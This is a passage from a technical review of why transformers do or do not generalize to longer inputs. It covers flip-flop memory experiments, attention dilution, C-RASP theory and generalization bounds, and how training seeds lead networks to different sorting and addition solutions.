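Parity is one of the two building blocks of solvable automata. The other is a rewritable memory, which the same five researchers studied a year later in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023). They trained networks on strings of 512 symbols in which instructions alternate with bits. The bit after "write" goes into memory, the bit after "ignore" is random and has no effect, and after "read" the network has to produce the bit in memory. For example, the answer to "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read" is 0.

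In training, 80% of the instructions were "ignore", and the rest were split evenly between "write" and "read". The test strings had the same length but a different mix. Sparse strings had 98% "ignore" instructions, so the network often had to look far back for the last write. A stretch of 100 instructions contains no write about once in 38,000 cases in training, but more than a third of the time in sparse strings. Dense strings had only 10% "ignore" instructions, so the last write was usually close by, but the network had to distinguish it from many earlier writes.

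Transformers could reach perfect accuracy on new strings from the training distribution and still make occasional errors on both sparse and dense strings. The error rate varied between seeds and even within a single training run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth as many strings made no errors in any of 100 runs. Liu and colleagues counted any accuracy below 100% as a failure because larger computations use such a memory repeatedly, so small error rates add up.

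The transformers were mostly right on sparse strings, even over very long distances, and made mistakes on dense ones. A network that used the shortcut of looking only at the most recent part of the string would do well on dense strings and have to guess whenever the last write was further back. This shortcut therefore cannot fully explain the transformers' behavior.

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers while looking for a way to eliminate these errors. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best by far, and it was the only change that came close to eliminating the errors reliably. With it, 6 of 25 runs had no detectable errors. But it also removes the need to generalize to unusual strings, so the result is weak evidence of what the network would have learned without the added strings. A penalty on diffuse attention cut the errors by about a factor of ten, while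 larger networks and longer training helped much less.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Part of the explanation may be the spreading of attention described earlier. Suppose a network has learned to give the position of the last write a score 5 points above every other position. Softmax replaces each score by its exponential and divides by the total, so among *n* symbols the target receives

*e*^5 / (*e*^5 + *n* − 1), where *e*^5 is about 148.

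With 50 symbols this is 148/(148 + 49), or 75%. With 500 symbols it is 148/(148 + 499), or 23%, and with 5,000 it is 3%. To keep 75% at 500 symbols, the network would need a margin of 7.3 instead of 5, and the required margin would rise by another 2.3 with each further tenfold increase in length.

The network can still answer correctly when the target's weight is low. Suppose, for simplicity, that every symbol carries a bit, a 1 counts as +1 and a 0 as −1, and the network answers according to the sign of the weighted average. At 50 symbols, the target has more than half the weight, so the others can never outweigh it. At 500 symbols they can, but only if about 65% of them disagree with the target, which practically never happens when they are random. At 5,000 symbols, only 51.5% need to disagree, which happens in about 2% of random strings. Errors from dilution alone should therefore be very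 rare at first and become more common with length. They should also be much more frequent in strings whose ignored bits mostly contradict the stored one.

At every length in this example, the network still gives its highest score to the position of the stored bit. It would always be right if it read only that position, but averaging across positions corrupts the answer. In this sense, dilution is imprecise execution of the right procedure, not a different function. Mohsenvand's experiment on picking the highest-priority item is direct evidence that trained networks can fail this way, because an exact reading of the same weights restored the right answers. Sharper attention would not fix parity by table, because the table would still have no entry for the more exact count.

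Some errors in one-bit memory probably have a cause other than dilution. Liu and colleagues show that even attention that selects a single position can select the wrong one unless the weights satisfy an exact condition. Suppose a write's score rises slightly with its position, which favors later writes, but is also slightly higher for a 1 than for a 0. An old 1 can then outscore a 0 written shortly after it. This mistake should be most common in dense strings, and sharper attention would only increase the network's confidence in the wrong answer. In some networks trained with the penalty on diffuse attention, Liu and colleagues found attention concentrated on the wrong write, such as one near the start of the string.

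The penalty's success is hard to interpret because the penalty acts during training, so it can change both the rule a network learns and how sharply the network applies it. Replacing soft attention with hard attention in trained networks would separate these effects. It should eliminate errors from diluted attention but not errors from ranking the writes incorrectly.

### State tracking in 2026

Both studies used small transformers and an old recurrent design. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) covers newer architectures and arranges the tasks in four levels, which it illustrates with variables in a computer program. At the lowest level, the program sets each variable only once. At the second, it can overwrite the value, as in the one-bit memory task. At the third, the new value can depend on the old one, as in parity. At the fourth, the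 program can swap values between variables, as in the five-room task.

In this analysis, a transformer that computes with a fixed number of bits can solve the write-once tasks at every length but not all of the overwriting ones. The exact boundary depends on how the network rounds its sums. Intuitively, overwriting requires the network to find the latest write, and with a fixed number of bits it can't give every position a different score as the string keeps getting longer. This limit may not matter at length 512, where two layers are enough for one-bit memory, but it does make the task harder for a transformer than it looks.

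The experiments used a new benchmark, StateBench, with up to 64,000 state changes. Networks with recurrent layers generalized fully on the first three levels and to a limited extent on the fourth. Transformers failed to generalize to longer inputs even on write-once tasks, which in theory they can solve at every length. That failure therefore reflects the solution training finds, or how precisely the trained network carries it out, rather than a limit on what a transformer can represent. On the fourth level, transformers did not even learn the training lengths. Liu and colleagues had reached over 99% on the five-room task in 2022, but that was the best of 20 runs, with the correct state supplied at every position.

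In Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent design, each symbol can multiply one direction of the hidden state by a factor. If that factor can be −1, the network can carry out the flipping procedure by reversing a sign at every 1. Some versions do not allow negative factors, and an earlier theorem had ruled out parity tracking in such networks. Yet they succeeded on the benchmark's third level. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* points out that the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and it constructs a network that uses rounding to tell strings of even length from strings of odd length. This does not establish that the trained networks rely on rounding, but it is a reason not to infer from a theorem about idealized networks that a real network must be using a shortcut.

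Lee separates the ability to read each event from the ability to compose events in order, which a state-tracking score combines. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small pretrained language model, gave the right state for 296 of 299 inputs with one event (a rearrangement of five items), but for only 2 of 299 inputs with two events, about what guessing would give. When a model with 27 billion weights answered directly, it usually copied the latest event and got 3 of 100 two-event inputs right. It got 96 of 100 right when it wrote out intermediate steps. Limits on arbitrarily long inputs cannot explain a failure at two events, and Lee does not claim that they do.

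Lee then left the small model's weights unchanged, trained a separate component to identify each event from the model's internal activations, and used an exact lookup table to compose the events. This system read every event correctly in all 299 inputs, each with 43,687 events. In a second run on a different computer, it misread one event across the 299 inputs. That was event 278 of its input, and the state was wrong from that point on, at 43,410 positions in all, although the lookup table made no errors. In the one-bit memory task, the next write would have erased such an error. Permutations never erase anything, so one misread event can make a correct procedure look broken for the rest of the input.

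## Theory of which tasks generalize to longer inputs

In the experiments so far, transformers sorted long lists fairly well but failed on parity. A theory that predicted such results from the task alone would help us interpret the failures. If a transformer has no solution that works at every length, its failure on long inputs isn't evidence that training produced a shortcut instead of an available algorithm. Since 2023, theorists have tried to make such predictions by asking which tasks can be solved by a short program in a language that mirrors the transformer's operations.

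### A two-line program

RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, is a language of this kind. A RASP program takes a sequence and returns another of the same length. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Some instructions, like the feedforward part of a layer, transform each position separately. Others, like attention, let each position gather information from all positions that meet some condition. In the version for language models, a position can gather information only from itself and earlier positions.

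Copying a string in which no symbol repeats takes two instructions. Suppose the marker ">" comes before and after the string, and the network then writes the copy one symbol at a time.

1. At every position, record the symbol one place back.
2. At the current position, find the earlier position whose record matches the current symbol, and output the symbol that stands there.

If the string is "a c d b" and the network has already written "a c", the program computes these records:

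| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | > | a | c | d | b | > | a | c |
| Record | none | > | a | c | d | b | > | a |

The current symbol, at position 8, is c. Only position 4 has recorded c as its preceding symbol, and position 4 holds d, so the program outputs d. It then outputs b, followed by the marker, which ends the copy. Neither instruction depends on the length of the string, so the program works at every length. Researchers call this mechanism an induction head, and even simple transformers learn it reliably.

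The program fails when a symbol repeats. In "a b a c", the positions holding b and c both record a as the preceding symbol, and the program does not specify which a the network has just copied. The network would have to use distance instead, which requires arithmetic on positions.

### The conjecture of 2023

Zhou and colleagues restricted RASP to RASP-L, a version they considered learnable. RASP-L programs use only small integers. They can compare two positions or move one step from a position, but they cannot add positions, halve them or do other arithmetic on them. A network that had learned to halve positions up to 20 would have no natural way to halve position 50.

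Their conjecture is that a transformer that has mastered the training distribution almost perfectly is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, a simple RASP-L program must express that solution, and the training data must be diverse enough to rule out every shorter program that fits them but fails elsewhere. The idea is that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the data, so it finds a shortcut when that program is not the general one. The conjecture predicts only behavior. Researchers who extract programs from the weights investigate whether trained networks actually carry out such programs.

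To test the conjecture, Zhou and colleagues trained transformers with learned position vectors and placed the examples at random offsets, so that training covered every position. They counted an answer as correct only if every symbol was right. The networks generalized on all four tasks with short programs. Those trained to count from one number to another in up to 60 symbols were nearly perfect at 150, and those trained to copy up to 40 distinct symbols were perfect at 50. Networks trained to sort or to find the most frequent symbol also generalized well. Networks did not generalize on addition, parity or copying strings made from only two different symbols, three tasks for which Zhou and colleagues could not write a short program. On addition and parity, accuracy was at chance on inputs just five symbols longer than those in training.

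Even tasks with a short program required varied training data. When all the training examples of the counting task had the same length, the networks did not generalize at all.

The experiments that changed a task's format are stronger evidence, because they changed which program the task needs without changing the underlying problem. For addition, Zhou and colleagues gave digits in the same column the same label, so the networks did not have to do arithmetic on positions. They then tested sums in which a carry runs through the whole number, such as 381 + 619. When the networks wrote the answer from the lowest digit up, most runs with training lengths above 40 digits were perfect at 50. When they wrote it from the highest digit down, which takes a much longer program, they did generalize only after the training data included carries of every length in equal measure. For parity, Zhou and colleagues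 had the networks write out the running answer at each 1, and every model trained on strings of up to 40 bits was then perfect at 50. But a scratchpad of intermediate steps for finding the most frequent symbol, which looked natural to people, needed a longer program and lowered accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the preference for short programs without using longer inputs. They trained a transformer to decide whether all of 20 bits were 1s, but in training a 0 appeared only among the first 15, so the network could have ignored the last five. When they moved the 0 into those five bits, the transformer was right every time. A single RASP-L instruction can search for a 0 anywhere, while ignoring the last five positions requires a longer program. In this case, RASP-L program length correctly predicted which of the two solutions training would find, while a rival measure of simplicity,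 the degree of the polynomial that computes the function, predicted the other.

The conjecture is weak in how it classifies tasks as hard. Zhou and colleagues called a task hard when they had not found a short RASP-L program for it, and finding the shortest program is probably intractable. They also did not specify RASP-L completely, so nobody could prove that a task lay outside it.

### C-RASP and the idealized learner

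In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a fully defined language built on counting. At each position, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition. It can add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". An extended version also allows local conditions, which concern positions at most a fixed distance back, and periodic ones, such as being at an even position.

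For example, to check whether brackets of one type are balanced, the program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and marks every position where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. It accepts the string if there are no marks and the two counts are equal at the end. It rejects "())(", which has two opening and two closing brackets, because the first three positions contain two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

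No C-RASP program can compute parity. As a count grows, the result of comparing it with another count changes only once, while parity changes with every additional 1. Huang and colleagues prove that nesting comparisons does not overcome this limit, even with local and periodic conditions.

With learned position vectors, no single transformer of fixed width covers all lengths. To connect programs with transformers, they therefore introduce limit transformers. A limit transformer is a theoretical device, never trained, with unlimited context and finite-precision weights. Each of its attention scores includes an extra term that depends on the two positions involved. The main theorem concerns limit transformers that are periodic, meaning that the position vectors repeat after a fixed number of places, and local, meaning that the extra term depends only on the distance between two positions and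 vanishes beyond a fixed distance. Every C-RASP program with local and periodic conditions has an equivalent limit transformer of this type.

The theorem also assumes an idealized learner. For each context size *n*, the learner chooses among transformers of any width whose weights have finite precision and whose use of position does not change when the whole input shifts. It keeps only those that give the correct output for every input of length up to *n*/2, then selects one whose penalty is within 1/*n* of the lowest possible value. The penalty adds up the numbers of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, the rank of the matrices that carry information through attention, and the strength of attention that depends on position alone.

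For any function *f*, the theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

- Some periodic and local limit transformer computes *f* at every length.
- Whenever the learner is applied to *f*, the penalties of the transformers it selects stay bounded as *n* grows, and from some size *N*₀ onward each of them matches *f* on all inputs up to the full length *n*.

These transformers attend only backwards, multiply their attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, round those scores, and have no layer normalization (a rescaling step in standard transformers). For transformers without positional encodings, the guarantee holds if a limit transformer that uses no positional information computes *f*.

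The proof works by elimination. Because the penalty is bounded, the learner can choose from only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one differs from *f* at some finite length. Training inputs that are long enough therefore rule out all the wrong ones. The proof does not show how large *N*₀ is.

Huang and colleagues found programs for majority, for brackets of one type, and for strings with equal blocks of a's, b's and c's. Copying is also possible when no symbol repeats. However, they prove that no periodic and local limit transformer can copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of any length. Suppose an input has two halves of *N* symbols each. In such a transformer, the first half affects the second only through a fixed number of summaries, such as counts, each of which takes about log *N* bits. When *N* = 1,000, a count holds about 10 bits, but copying an arbitrary binary string requires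 all 1,000 bits.

The theorem does not strictly imply failure on parity or on a simple version of the one-bit memory task. For both tasks, the impossibility proof covers only C-RASP, and it is unknown whether limit transformers can do more than C-RASP. Even for copying and addition, the theorem does not rule out success at twice the training length, because Huang and colleagues prove failure only when the test length grows fast enough relative to the training length.

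Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. As predicted, the transformers generalized on the 13 regular languages that had programs and failed on the four that provably had none. Eight algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern. However, Huang and colleagues chose the network size and training settings partly by performance on strings of up to 100 symbols, so the short training strings alone did not determine the outcome.

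### A test on 125 regular languages

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, August 2026) gives a complete answer for regular languages, in the form of an algorithm that determines whether a regular language has a C-RASP program without positional conditions. The algorithm works on the language's syntactic monoid, the finite collection of distinct effects that strings can have on the automaton's state, and runs in time polynomial in the monoid's size. Neither building block of the Krohn-Rhodes theorem, the rewritable memory or the counter modulo a prime, has such a program. The regular languages that have one are those one can build by combining brackets nested to a limited depth.

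Similar languages can differ in whether they have a C-RASP program. The language of strings made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", in any order, has one, but the language made of "ab" and "aabb" does not. Transformers generalized only on the first. Let the balance be the number of a's minus the number of b's so far. Within "bbaa" the balance runs −1, −2, −1, 0, so at −1 a program has to determine whether the balance is falling or rising. It can compare how often the balance has fallen to −1 with how often it has fallen to −2. Each finished "bbaa" adds one to both totals, so they differ only between the first b and the second. Within "aabb" the balance runs 1, 2, 1, 0, and the same problem arises at 1. But the balance also rises to 1 in "ab", which never reaches 2. Each "ab" therefore adds to only one of the totals, and their difference no longer identifies the position in the current block.

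Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 125 regular languages, using 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols for each, and tested them on strings of up to 500 symbols. The networks had no positional encodings and had to output the state of the language's automaton after each symbol. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths on languages for which a program existed, but collapsed soon after length 50 on the rest.

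These results come from networks selected for doing well on long strings. For each language, Yang and colleagues chose the network size and learning rate that did best on the longest test strings, among the combinations that had reached 100% on the training lengths. They then tried up to 1,000 seeds until five runs had reached 100% on the training lengths, and plotted the best of the five. This selection makes the failures more convincing, because even the networks that did best on long strings failed. The successes show only that training can find a general solution, since other seeds may not find it.

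### Scratchpads

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof et al., 2026) applied the theory to models that write intermediate steps. A scratchpad makes parity possible in C-RASP. The program alternates between writing "even" and "odd", starting with "even", and stops when it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. For an input with three 1s, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. Each step only requires comparing counts.

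But scratchpads have a limit too. Kraus and colleagues prove that if a C-RASP program with local and periodic conditions can write a task's scratchpad using a fixed set of symbols, the task belongs to TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such scratchpad solves the five-room task, although transformers with scratchpads can in principle simulate any computer program. For a task outside TC0, the idealized learner must fail for infinitely many training lengths if the test length grows fast enough. The limit disappears if the vocabulary may grow with the input, so that every memory location has its own label. The digit labels that Zhou and colleagues used for addition are a simple case.

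### How long training inputs must be

The theorem of Huang and colleagues guarantees generalization to longer inputs once the training inputs are long enough. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, March 2026) proved that no computable formula gives a sufficient training length in general.

Their result concerns pairs of C-RASP programs of size at most *c* that recognize different languages. Each pair has a shortest string on which the two programs disagree. Let *N* be the length of the longest of these strings over all pairs. A learner that knows the right answer for every string up to length *N*, and knows that a program of size at most *c* solves the task, has enough information to identify the language. *N* is finite for each *c*, but no computable function of *c* gives an upper bound on it for every *c*, even if programs may nest their counts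 only two deep.

The proof by Yang and colleagues converts any polynomial equation in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts only strings whose symbol counts solve the equation. To express 3 × 2 = 6, for example, a string contains three x's, two y's and six z's, with the z's in blocks of three, and the program compares counts to check the size of the blocks. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string. With a computable length bound, an algorithm could determine whether a solution exists by checking all strings up to that length. Matiyasevich proved, in answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, that no algorithm can determine this for every equation.

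The result also holds for transformers with as few as two layers, if they use a fixed number of bits outside attention and do not round inside it. Not every task needs very long training inputs, however. Chen, Ma and Li had already proved that, for programs that do not nest their counts, the training length needed is bounded by a polynomial in the program's largest constant.

Yang and colleagues also found a fragment of C-RASP with a computable bound on the input length needed to tell two programs apart. Its comparisons use only non-negative numbers, so a program can check whether a count reaches a fixed threshold but not whether there are more a's than b's. If two programs in this fragment disagree on any string, they disagree on one whose length is at most exponential in their size. This bound cannot be improved in the worst case. For example, a program that accepts only the string of one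 million a's needs about 20 bits to store the number, but no shorter string distinguishes it from a program that rejects every string. The fragment corresponds to transformers that use a fixed number of bits everywhere, including inside attention. For these, the required length is exponential in a polynomial of the precision, width and depth.

Some of these long strings have short descriptions, such as "a million a's followed by a b". *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) measures a string's length by the length of such a description, in which a block may carry a repeat count in binary. The paper proves that if two programs disagree on any string, they disagree on one whose description length is polynomial in the size of the programs. The theorem covers the non-negative fragment and programs that do not nest their counts,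 but not C-RASP as a whole. The string can still be exponentially long, but there are only exponentially many short descriptions, so a learner needs at most exponentially many examples, where the previous bound was doubly exponential.

Zetzsche and colleagues use this to address an apparent counterexample. The task is to accept a string if its number of a's is even and at most 2*k*. For any fixed *k*, a C-RASP program can list the allowed counts (0, 2, 4 and so on), so the theory predicts that transformers generalize. Yet they fail at moderate values of *k*. The list grows in proportion to *k*, while a program for the threshold task, which checks for more than *k* a's, only has to store *k*, which takes about log *k* bits. The new upper bound on the number of examples needed is therefore exponential in *k* for the parity task and polynomial in *k* for the threshold task. In experiments with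 *k* from 2 to 64, transformers stayed at or above 93.8% on the threshold task at two to three times the training length. The explanation fits these results, but Zetzsche and colleagues acknowledge that it is incomplete, because an upper bound does not prove that a task needs that many examples.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) gives bounds that cover both the length and the number of training strings. They apply to transformers that round every value to a fixed finite set, have neither positional encodings nor layer normalization, and let each position attend only to strictly earlier ones. The paper proves that if two such transformers agree on every string up to some length *C*, they agree on every string. *C* depends on the size of both networks, the precision and the alphabet. The proof can track the comparison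 of the two networks with an automaton that never returns to a state it has left and passes through at most about *C* states. If the networks disagree on any string, they must therefore disagree on one with at most *C* symbols.

With random samples, the guarantee becomes statistical. The target must be a transformer of this type with no more layers, heads or width than the learner's. The learner draws weights uniformly at random until they fit all *N* training strings, which come independently and uniformly from all strings of up to *K* symbols. Choose an error level ε between 0 and 1 and a failure probability δ below 1/5. For an alphabet of *s* symbols, the theorem requires

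*N* ≥ (*B* log *p* + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε, and

*K* ≥ *s*(*C* + log(1/ε) + √(log²(1/ε) + 2*C* log(1/ε))),

where *p* is the number of values the network can represent and *B* depends on the sizes of the networks and the alphabet. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is then below 3ε on random strings up to any length from *K* upward. The guarantee is about random strings, so a network that meets it can still fail on rare ones.

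Henry and colleagues also show that longer strings can replace many short ones. In their bound, the number of strings needed is inversely proportional to the probability of at least *C* successes in *K* trials, where *K* is the maximum string length and each trial succeeds with probability 1/*s* for an alphabet of *s* symbols. With two symbols and *C* = 10, this probability is 1 in 1,024 for strings of up to 10 symbols and about 59% for strings of up to 20. Doubling the maximum length therefore cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600.

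Henry and colleagues found the same general pattern in experiments with ordinary training. They used Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, and kept only runs with perfect training accuracy. In one task, the network had to determine whether a string contained every letter of an alphabet. Larger alphabets required longer training strings and more of them, though fewer were needed when the strings were longer. But the theorem's constants are too large to give realistic figures for a particular network.

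### Consequences for length tests

If a task has no suitable program, failure on long inputs is expected. For parity, the table of counts is itself a C-RASP program, correct up to its last entry. Without a general program, training on longer strings only produces a longer table. The failure then reflects what a transformer can express at every length, so it is weak evidence that training favors shortcuts. Failure is more informative when a suitable program exists. In counting with training examples of a single length, for instance, the general solution was available, but the data did not lead training to it.

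The bounds also limit what passing a length test can show. Two C-RASP programs can agree on every string up to the tested length and differ on longer ones, and no computable function of program size gives a test length that always rules this out. Assuming fixed precision does give such a length, but it excludes some tasks on which transformers generalize in practice, such as majority. As with He and Wu's result, passing the test is conclusive only when combined with knowledge of how the network computes.

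### Idealized learners and gradient descent

The main objection to this theory is that nobody trains transformers the way it assumes. Huang and colleagues assume a learner that fits every short input exactly and comes arbitrarily close to the minimum of a penalty that ordinary training does not use. Gradient descent uses only a sample of inputs and adjusts the weights in small steps from a random start, so it may never reach a solution that the idealized learner would select.

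Huang and colleagues reply that guarantees for gradient descent are hard to prove, and that standard learning theory assumes test inputs resemble training inputs, which excludes length generalization. They also argue that the penalty is not arbitrary, because in a wide network with random initial weights, attention between distant positions starts out weak and should stay weak without training examples at those distances. Their strongest argument is that the theory predicts which tasks generalize, as the 125-language test has since confirmed. This is better evidence that C-RASP predicts generalization than that the idealized learner describes training, because other learners could favor the same tasks.

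Henry and colleagues defend random guessing of weights as a rough, incomplete model of gradient descent. Solutions that many weight settings implement are easier to guess, and there is evidence that gradient descent favors them too. In their experiments, the size of the learner's network mattered less than the bound suggests.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* defends idealization differently, arguing that if length generalization is provably hard for a learner that sees every short example and optimizes perfectly, it should be at least as hard for gradient descent on a sample. This is right about guarantees, because if two programs fit all the data up to some length, they also fit any sample of those data. But gradient descent may still find the right one, because of its inductive bias or by chance.

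## Repeated training runs that reach different solutions

If researchers change only the seed and keep the architecture and data the same, any difference between the trained networks is due to chance. When some runs pass a length test and others fail it, the architecture can represent a solution that works at those lengths and training can find it, so the failures need another explanation. By contrast, for the regular languages that have no C-RASP program, Yang and colleagues averaged the five best runs for each language and found that failure on longer strings was consistent across seeds.

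### Adding 100-digit numbers

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 25 million weights to add numbers of up to 40 digits. They combined three techniques from earlier studies (writing the answer lowest digit first, column labels and randomized position labels) with a positional encoding called FIRE. FIRE adjusts attention scores according to distance, which it rescales to between 0 and 1. The best of 10 runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums entirely right.

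The 10 runs used the same examples in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. All of them reached a training loss near zero and added perfectly at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Zhou, Alon and colleagues then trained 15 models by combining three sets of initial weights with five data orders. Even with the same initial weights, changing the data order could change the result substantially, although some initial weights gave good results with every order. Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the variation only slightly.

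*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) traced similar variation to the initial weights alone. It trained transformers on addition up to 16 digits and on related tasks up to 32. Across five seeds with identical data, some networks could then add numbers of 17 to 32 digits, and others could not.

These differences do not prove that the networks learned different procedures. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that, excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, over 90% of the errors on 100-digit sums were single-digit mistakes, spread roughly evenly over the positions. This looks more like occasional slips in the right procedure than like a wrong rule. Exact-match scoring counts an answer as wrong if any digit is wrong, and long answers have more digits to get wrong, so some of the variation between seeds may reflect how reliably the networks carry out the same procedure.

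### Two clusters of runs

Fifteen runs are too few to show whether results vary continuously or fall into groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 networks of each size on addition. They used the same digit order and column labels, but with rotary encoding. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. Every run of the smallest networks failed the test. Once the networks had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer, the runs split into a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster.

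As the networks grew further, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size. Someone who trained one network of each size could therefore see an ability appear suddenly, even though the probability of learning it had risen gradually.

Exact-match scoring might have created the two clusters by turning small differences in precision into large differences in score. To check this, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure. They took the network's loss on the worst digit of each sum and averaged it over all the sums. (Loss is higher when the network gives the correct digit a lower probability.) The runs still formed two clusters. This is better evidence that the networks differ in kind, although it does not identify the procedure that the networks in either cluster use.

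Zhao and colleagues also trained 250 networks of each size to count from one number to another. This task has a short RASP-L program, so the 2023 conjecture predicts length generalization. The networks trained on up to 30 symbols and had to produce 60. All one-layer networks failed at 60, whatever their width, despite near-perfect accuracy at 30. With two layers, about a quarter of the runs failed. A short program does not guarantee that every run will find a general solution.

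In four-layer networks trained to count, average accuracy first fell and then rose as width increased. The successful runs improved steadily over the same range, so the dip came from fewer runs succeeding.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion weights, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, the 80 runs split into two clusters. Runs in one cluster scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format, while runs in the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The general training loss showed no such split. When more than 20% of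 the mixture was MMLU, all 80 runs scored around the guessing level or above.

A model with 1.5 billion weights had no failing cluster at 10%, but this is weak evidence about scale because the larger model made five passes over the data and the smaller one made only two. Each model's runs also started from mostly identical weights, and the clusters differed in whether the runs had learned an answer format, which has little to do with length.

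### Two ways to sort a list

The clearest evidence that different seeds can lead to different procedures comes from *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, by Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues. They trained transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers, drawn at random from 1 to 256 in the main comparison. After writing each number, the network must find the next larger one in the input. A single attention layer can do this, but the networks had two, each with one attention head, and no positional encoding. All runs used the same data in the same order, and the networks that learned the task sorted the training lengths perfectly, with a loss near zero.

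Gatmiry and colleagues then switched off the second attention layer in each trained network. The share of lists that a network sorted correctly either stayed at about 100% or fell to about 0%. They call the networks that stayed at about 100% single-stage, because their sorting depends on only one attention layer, and the others two-stage. Switching off the first attention layer reduced every network to 0%. Two-stage networks also sorted longer lists almost perfectly, while single-stage networks failed on them.

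The reason is that longer lists pack the numbers more closely. If a list contains *K* different numbers from 1 to *N*, the average gap between neighbors in the sorted list is (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1), and the probability that a given gap is exactly 1 is *K*/*N*. With *N* = 256 and 16 numbers, the average gap is about 15, and one gap in 16 is 1. With 128 numbers, the average is about 2, and half the gaps are 1. With 256 numbers, the list contains every number, so every gap is 1. An average training list has about one pair of consecutive numbers, so the network learns to handle isolated pairs, but training lists hardly ever contain many close numbers together.

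Single-stage networks have trouble with crowded lists because their attention spreads over several numbers. At the training length, it gave a weight above 4% to about 3.6 numbers on average, and the later parts of the network had to pick the right one from this mixture. At eight times the training length, the average rose to 8.7, and attention dilution may have contributed to the increase. In two-stage networks, the first attention layer gave weights above 4% to only 1.5 numbers at the training length and 3.1 at eight times that length.

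In two-stage networks, the first attention layer mostly handles cases in which the next number is close, and the second handles larger gaps. After Gatmiry and colleagues switched off the second layer, most two-stage networks could still find the next number when the gap was 1, although they could no longer sort whole lists. The first layer also seems to help the second by giving it a rough upper limit for its search. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a particular number, the second layer usually attended to numbers between the current number and that one.

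A shuffled list of 16 consecutive numbers distinguishes two-stage from single-stage networks even at the training length, because only the two-stage networks can sort it. Fewer than one random list in 10^22 has this form, and each network trained on only about 250 million lists. Longer inputs simply make a rare kind of input common, as with parity strings that contain too many 1s.

With longer training lists of 64 numbers, even single-stage networks could sort consecutive numbers. But large gaps between numbers were now rare in training, and networks of both types failed on gaps that networks trained on shorter lists could handle.

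### Steering by initialization

Gatmiry and colleagues could control which solution emerged by changing the size of the initial weights. The numbers ranged from 1 to 128, and they ran each condition with 100 seeds. When the initial weights in both layers had a standard deviation of 0.01, 26% of the networks became two-stage. Raising the second layer's standard deviation to 0.013 increased the share to 100%, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to 0%.

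The suggested explanation is that a layer with larger initial weights receives larger updates at first and so develops sooner. If the first layer learns to sort before the second is involved, training does not push the second to change. Consistent with this, the second attention layer of a single-stage network almost never attended to the number the network was about to write. The steered networks mostly generalized as expected for their type, although some two-stage networks did worse on long lists when the second layer's initial weights were too large.

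Results from only a few seeds can also be misleading. If 26% of runs reach the general solution, three runs will all miss it about 41% of the time, and ten runs will all miss it about 5% of the time. He and Wu trained three seeds per task when they reran the 15 tasks, so three failures on a task are weak evidence that training cannot find a general solution.

Networks were also more likely to be two-stage when the task was harder. With numbers up to 64, nearly all were single-stage, while with numbers up to 512 most were two-stage. Wider networks were less likely to be two-stage. With numbers up to 256, every network was two-stage when it represented each number by a list of 32 values, and none was when it used 80. Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that networks use the second layer when the task is hard for their capacity.

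Design changes can also affect how much results vary between seeds without much changing the average. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) trained recurrent networks on addition modulo 5 up to length 40 and tested them at length 80. Over seven seeds, accuracy averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. After they added attention over the network's proposed updates to its hidden state, the average was 71% and the standard deviation was 8 points. Switching off this attention at test time barely changed either figure, so the attention had mainly affected what the networks learned in training. However, seven seeds is a small sample for comparing standard deviations.

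### Do simpler solutions generalize better?

Among the networks trained to sort, those that used one attention layer generalized worse than those that used two. If using fewer attention layers makes a solution simpler, this result contradicts many researchers' expectation that simpler solutions generalize better.

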